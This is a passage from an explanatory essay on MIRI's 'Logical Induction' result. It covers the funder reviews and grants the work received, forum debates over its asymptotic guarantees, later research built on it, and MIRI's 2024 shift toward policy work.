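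Some of these criticisms do not apply to "Logical Induction". It derives its properties from one criterion about betting, which better explains why anyone should want them, and the digits of π are a natural example. The objections about running time and finite deadlines apply in full. So does the adviser's doubt about relevance, that safety problems would probably not come from a system failing to notice patterns in mathematics.

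The paper on theorem provers did much better. Its outside reviewer called it "an important milestone" and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But both advisers who reviewed it doubted that the problem it addressed would arise in practical AI systems.

### Soares's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked Soares to predict how they would go. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published his answers. For the three papers with public reviews, he gave these probabilities:

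| Paper | Judgement | Bad | Meh | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive Coherence | Outside reviewers | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Inductive Coherence | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Inductive Coherence | Advisers, on importance for AI risk | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence | Outside reviewers | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | Outside reviewers | 25% | 65% | 10% |
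| Proof-Producing Reflection | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | Advisers, on importance for AI risk | 55% | 30% | 15% |

He also gave a 70 per cent chance that Christiano would see the two forerunners together as legitimate progress on logical uncertainty.

The forecasts were fairly accurate about the forerunners and too pessimistic about the theorem-prover paper. Soares had also said that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one found several gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence". In one step, the proof applied an inequality that holds for a fixed number to a number that depended on chance. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

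Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that neither forerunner was particularly compelling on its own. In his view, they were interesting because they were hard to combine, and that difficulty had led to the "much more interesting" logical induction. He had thought of the pair as a single result when he sent them. On running time, he answered that the existing ideal methods were uncomputable, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable" in that context, which he counted as progress.

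Soares also defended the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper against a reviewer who had asked why it did not use a standard method that averages many experts' forecasts, giving more weight to experts with better records. He replied that the paper contained an example designed to make this method fail. In it, long delays let a few lucky coin tosses dominate the experts' records, so the method ends up confidently following the wrong expert.

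Soares thought the Q-learning research was a good place to focus safety effort, but he expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI. He traced the deeper disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. These beliefs explain why he would work on ideal reasoners, but they don't address the adviser's point that a long-run guarantee gives little assurance about a system that has to act now.

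### The first grant and a $1,000 bet

Open Philanthropy announced a $500,000 grant to MIRI shortly before "Logical Induction" came out. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They judged the reviewed output comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student.

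Open Philanthropy paid the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with explaining early why it is hard to give an AI system the right values. MIRI had said that its unpublished fifth result was more impressive than the others, and Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could read a write-up.

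Gregory Lewis, commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the review was worse news for MIRI than its staff admitted. He called the graduate-student comparison harsh but found it worrying that the funder remained unconvinced after so much effort. Dewey alone had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. Lewis was sceptical of the explanation that even experts needed long conversations with MIRI to see the work's value. The "buzz around logical induction" did not reassure him, because the bloggers behind it were former staff or people already in MIRI's sphere of influence.

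Soares replied that Yuan had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013 and had occasionally tutored its staff, but that as far as he knew MIRI had never worked with Aaronson. Lewis apologised if he had overstated Aaronson's connection. Lewis's objection still had some force, because Yuan had written the most detailed favourable account, and the eminent mathematicians who commented on that account had not endorsed the paper.

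Lewis had also bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds over whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable to MIRI's research, with the loser paying the winner's chosen charity. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI as the recipient. Lewis later added to his comment that he was "wiser, albeit poorer", and wrote that MIRI was evidently doing better than he had supposed.

### The 2017 grant

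In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was by far the largest contribution it had received. The grant covered half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

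Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment of MIRI after two years. It acted sooner largely because of one "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding both in the field and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody equally respected who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups working on AI risk.

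Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about the quality of MIRI's work, but on the basis of one reader's review. It said that it would not normally make a comparable grant on that basis alone, and that the review counted as much as it did because of the earlier case for MIRI. Given the balance of its advisers' opinions, it was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. In 2016 it had said that it would probably want a stronger argument for the relevance of agent foundations, or successes elsewhere, before renewing its support in the longer term. In its 2017 announcement, it did not say that anyone had supplied that argument.

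### The academic record

Garrabrant and colleagues posted the full paper as a preprint on the day of the announcement. On 21 September 2016 they also posted it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a repository where complexity theorists share new work, and on 7 December 2020 they released a fifth version of the preprint. In the discussion with Lewis, Bensinger said that MIRI was submitting the paper to journals and called it a good example of work that was both useful in itself and likely to start academic collaborations.

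A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared in the proceedings of the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, whose participants include computer scientists, economists and philosophers. It omitted the proofs for lack of space and did not mention AI in the abstract or introduction. Garrabrant and colleagues instead placed the work in a philosophical tradition, for example by presenting their criterion as the kind of weaker Dutch book condition that Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for. They also credited Aaronson with a compelling case that computational complexity must help answer questions about logical uncertainty.

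The short paper made the result look tidier than the full paper did, because it listed the 12 features of good reasoning that logical inductors have but left out the five that the full paper had listed as missing. Garrabrant and colleagues were otherwise modest. They again called logical induction a partial solution and said the criterion captured "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. They also admitted that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs was "not very transparent", and that someone might still find a more principled account of how a single logical inference should change a probability.

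## What the guarantees are worth and what was built on them

Most of the properties that MIRI announced hold only "eventually". People argued at length on MIRI's research forum about whether such asymptotic guarantees are informative about a reasoner that has to stop and act. The argument began with a critic's Tumblr essay, which the critic defended on the forum as IAFF User 240. The critic accepted the theorems but disputed the definitions, arguing that the logical induction criterion is too weak to pick out methods that perform well in any realistic amount of time.

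### No date for accuracy

Running time is a separate problem, and MIRI had conceded it by calling the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)". Even if a computer could produce each day's prices instantly, no program could work out in general how many days it would have to run before a price is close to its final value.

Another commenter on the forum explained why. The commenter supposed that a program could take any sentence and name a day on which the sentence's price is within 25 cents of its limit. The limit for a provable sentence is $1, so its price that day would be at least 75 cents. The limit for a refutable sentence is zero, so its price would be at most 25 cents. A computer could then decide which sentences are priced above 50 cents on their named days, and these would include all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones.

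No such collection can exist. If it did, someone could write a program that looks up the sentence "this program prints 1", prints 0 if the sentence is in the collection, and prints 1 if it is not. The program always finishes, so arithmetic can prove what it prints. If it prints 0, the sentence is refutable but in the collection. If it prints 1, the sentence is provable but missing from the collection.

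In June 2026, three philosophers of science, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, reached the same barrier in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They proved that no computable function can obey the laws of probability over the sentences of arithmetic and give every theorem probability 1. A program can at best approach such a function in the limit, as a logical inductor's prices do. They call such limiting probabilities "wholly unsatisfying" because no one knows at any finite stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They don't object to long-run guarantees as such. Statisticians routinely rely on them, but usually know how fast their estimates improve as the sample grows.

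A defender can answer that the more interesting theorems concern the price of a claim long before anyone checks it, such as 10 cents for a claim about a new digit of π, rather than prices in the limit. But these theorems also say only that prices become good eventually, and the critic pointed out that they hold for one trader at a time. Each pattern has its own day after which prices reflect it, and there may be no day by which they reflect every pattern in an infinite set. By day n the algorithm has admitted only the first n traders on its list, which can be in any order. If someone altered the algorithm to stop admitting traders after some extremely distant day, it would lose its guarantees, but its prices would stay the same throughout the lifetime of anyone now using it.

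The critic compared this to two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method usually gets very close to the crossing within a few steps. Testing every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets as close as you like eventually, but it is useless. Both methods converge, so knowing that a method converges does not tell you whether it is useful.

### A ceiling on winnings

Vanessa Kosoy, who extended the betting idea in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), replied that complexity theory and statistical learning theory are full of asymptotic results. On this view, the paper proves that a reasoner with certain properties can exist but does not offer a practical way to build one. Kosoy gave neural networks as an example. According to learning theory, the network that best fits enough data will predict well, but finding it can be intractable. Researchers used gradient descent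 instead, which worked for reasons nobody could explain. There might likewise be efficient algorithms related to logical induction.

"Existence proof" is a fair description of the result. MIRI had not known whether one method could both respect logical relations and learn frequencies, and a single algorithm settles that question, however slow it is. The appeal to other asymptotic theory is less convincing, since much of that theory also gives convergence rates.

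The best reply on the forum, made by Kosoy and another commenter, was that a trader's winnings have a ceiling, which limits the mistakes it can exploit. The ceiling depends on the weight that the algorithm gives the trader at the start. In the proof, the trading firm can gain at most $1, and its members' combined losses can cost it at most $2, so one member's winnings multiplied by its weight cannot exceed $3. The seventh trader with a budget of $3 has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁻³, or 1/1,024, so it can never win more than $3,072. If this is the trader that sells overpriced digits of π and earns about 10 cents on each settled share, it can profit from the mistake on at most about 31,000 shares.

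Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff induction has a similar guarantee. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so giving 50 per cent to the true outcome loses one bit. A forecaster that averages many hypotheses can lose at most a fixed number of bits more than any one of them, and that number depends only on the hypothesis's starting weight. For a weight of 1/1,024 it is 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

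The ceiling limits how much a mistake can lose but sets no deadline for the mistakes to stop. The π trader waits for old claims to settle before it sells again, so 31,000 sales could take any length of time. In seminar slides from autumn 2016, Critch had noted how much settlement matters. As far as he could tell, a gambler can avoid exploitation while being well calibrated only on bets that settle quickly enough.

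The ceiling also doubles with each place on the list. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, which is too high to offer any protection. The critic therefore thought the order of the traders would decide whether any such method worked in practice. Kosoy suggested ranking them by the length of their programs, so that simple patterns come first, as they do in Solomonoff induction. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Kosoy had no idea whether different languages would lead to similar prices.

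The other commenter argued that even a better theory could not name a day after which no trader gains much, because a trader's program can contain a fact that is hard to discover. If exactly one of 1,000 claims is true and nothing tells them apart, each will be priced at around a tenth of a cent. A trader that happens to have the true one written into its code can multiply its money a thousandfold, and new cases like this never stop arising. The commenter concluded that guarantees for one trader at a time are as much as anyone can ask for, and added that a single efficient trader can enforce a great many patterns at once. The critic concluded instead that if the framework rules out the obvious improvement, it may be the wrong one.

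The two largely agreed on practical use. The commenter, who used logical induction in research, conceded that the traders are not really an ensemble method and that linking them to the ensemble literature was confusing. No practical algorithm was likely to look much like a logical inductor, partly because fixed points are hard to find. This counts against the hope in MIRI's announcement that the work would inspire new ensemble methods.

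Critch, who co-wrote the paper, later accepted much of the complaint about finite time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda he also co-wrote, notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. *ARCHES* treats both as gaps that further work could fill. But the argument about the collection of sentences shows that nobody will fill one gap, the lack of a general method for telling when a price is close to its limit.

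### The limiting prices fail the test

A forum contributor called Diffractor found that a market fails the logical induction criterion if it posts the final, limiting prices from the first day. These prices obey all the laws of probability and value every theorem at $1, but some efficient trader can still make unlimited profit from them. This is strange because one would expect a good reasoner's final opinions to pass any test that its early opinions pass.

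Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, called the result puzzling but far from damning. A logical inductor still learns to trust its later prices over its earlier ones, which is most of what people want from the idea of improving opinions. Demski and Sam Eisenstat had also studied a weaker criterion that constant prices can meet. As Demski remembered their theorem, the weakening makes little difference in practice, because any pricing rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. Constant prices can meet the weaker criterion only if someone has tailored them to a particular deductive process, in which case they contain the answers from the start and involve no learning.

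Demski concluded that the paper emphasised the wrong thing. It defines a logical inductor relative to one deductive process, but he thought the interesting achievement was a single algorithm that works for all of them. MIRI's algorithm does work for all of them, so Diffractor's result does not undermine it. This defence depends on a theorem that Demski stated from memory, warning that it might need further technical assumptions. He had still not written up the theorem when a reader later asked for it.

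### Forecasting with partial knowledge

Researchers soon applied the traders to problems outside logic. Kosoy, who was more interested in forecasting than in mathematics, used gamblers to handle models that describe only part of the world. For example, a model might specify that every second bit of a data stream is 0 and leave the other bits unspecified. Ordinary Bayesian forecasting struggles here because each of its hypotheses has to assign probabilities to the whole stream. If the other bits follow no pattern that the hypotheses cover, all of the hypotheses are wrong.

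Kosoy assigns gamblers to each incomplete model, and their bets are sure to make money if the model is true. In the example, a gambler buys "the next bit is 0" before every second bit whenever the price is noticeably below $1. If the model is right, the gambler never loses a bet, so a forecaster that no gambler can exploit must move its price for those bits towards $1. It can do so without a model of the other bits. The main theorem covers any countable set of incomplete models, and under it the forecasts come to agree with every true model in the set. This is a real extension of the method, but it shares the weakness the critic had identified, as the critic pointed out on the forum.

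### Choosing without omniscience

The closest thing to what MIRI had hoped for in decision theory came seven years after the announcement, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). The paper starts from the problem that standard theories of choice assume logical omniscience, which is unrealistic and leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. Such cases are common in game theory, because each player is part of the environment that the other players are trying to predict.

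In their theory, an agent's rationality depends on how it treats hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend choices and predict the rewards. A rational agent has to test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the high rewards they predict. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some new, distant digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and predicts an average of 20 cents will fail its tests, since the tickets pay about 10 cents on average. The agent ends up taking the 15 cents, and it doesn't need a theory of the digits to do so.

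This avoids the difficulty of asking what a deterministic program would have done otherwise, because the agent learns what an action leads to by taking it. The approach suits recurring choices. It helps much less with a choice the agent faces only once or an action too dangerous to test, which are the cases that worry people about AI. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a type of game theory result that describes the wide range of outcomes players can settle into when they meet repeatedly.

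### Bets that no proof settles

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, called logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and proposed an alternative. They objected, among other things, that a logical inductor takes its formal theory for granted. The deductive process publishes the theorems of, say, Peano arithmetic, but the framework doesn't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would like to be able to say that formal theories deserve trust because they earn a lot of money on the market.

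They also complain that the framework ignores the inner structure of sentences, and so does not connect "some number has this property" with claims about particular numbers as probability theory would. This is only partly fair, because in the limit a logical inductor prices the claim that some number has the property at least as high as the claim that any particular number has it. Probability theorists often require something stronger, that the probability of "some number has this property" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. Mercier and colleagues show that if probabilities meet this condition and also give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, they cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed.

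The alternative replaces proof with a game. Consider the false sentence "some number is at least as large as every number". Checking it on ever larger finite ranges is misleading, because every finite range has a largest member, which makes the sentence look true. In the game, the owner of a share has to name a finite list of candidates, perhaps the numbers up to 1,000. The opponent then picks numbers to test them against, such as 1,001. A quick calculation shows that none of the candidates is large enough, so the share is worthless. Play always ends with a claim that a calculation can settle, so nobody has to choose a formal theory first. The drawback is that traders are pricing the right to play the game, so they no longer have a reason to push the price to the probability they give the sentence.

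### Programs that read each other

In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine connected logical induction with current AI in *Math for AI safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on safety problems. One of these problems is how AI agents will treat each other when they can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first.

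FairBot either finds a proof or does not, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Ten years after the announcement, Levine suggests using a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" as a precise definition of that confidence. Levine gives no algorithm or experiment that uses this definition, and the open problem at the end of the discussion is about proof length.

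Recent theories of agents that are part of the world they reason about have mostly used reflective oracles rather than logical induction, at least where they build on Solomonoff induction. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with agents whose possible worlds contain other agents of the same kind. An agent's hypotheses must include the true world, along with the other agents in it, which could make the definition circular. The paper uses a reflective oracle to prove that a consistent solution exists. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) lists both "Logical Induction" and Kosoy's paper among its references, but its title names the older tool. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, so this line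 of work also goes back to MIRI's circle, though not to the 2016 result.

### MIRI changes course

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now take priority over technical research. It had come to think that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that the better hope was for governments to agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI did not base this judgement on any fault in logical induction. But Soares had defended basic research in 2016 partly because it might influence which kind of advanced AI came first, and MIRI no longer expected to have enough time for that.
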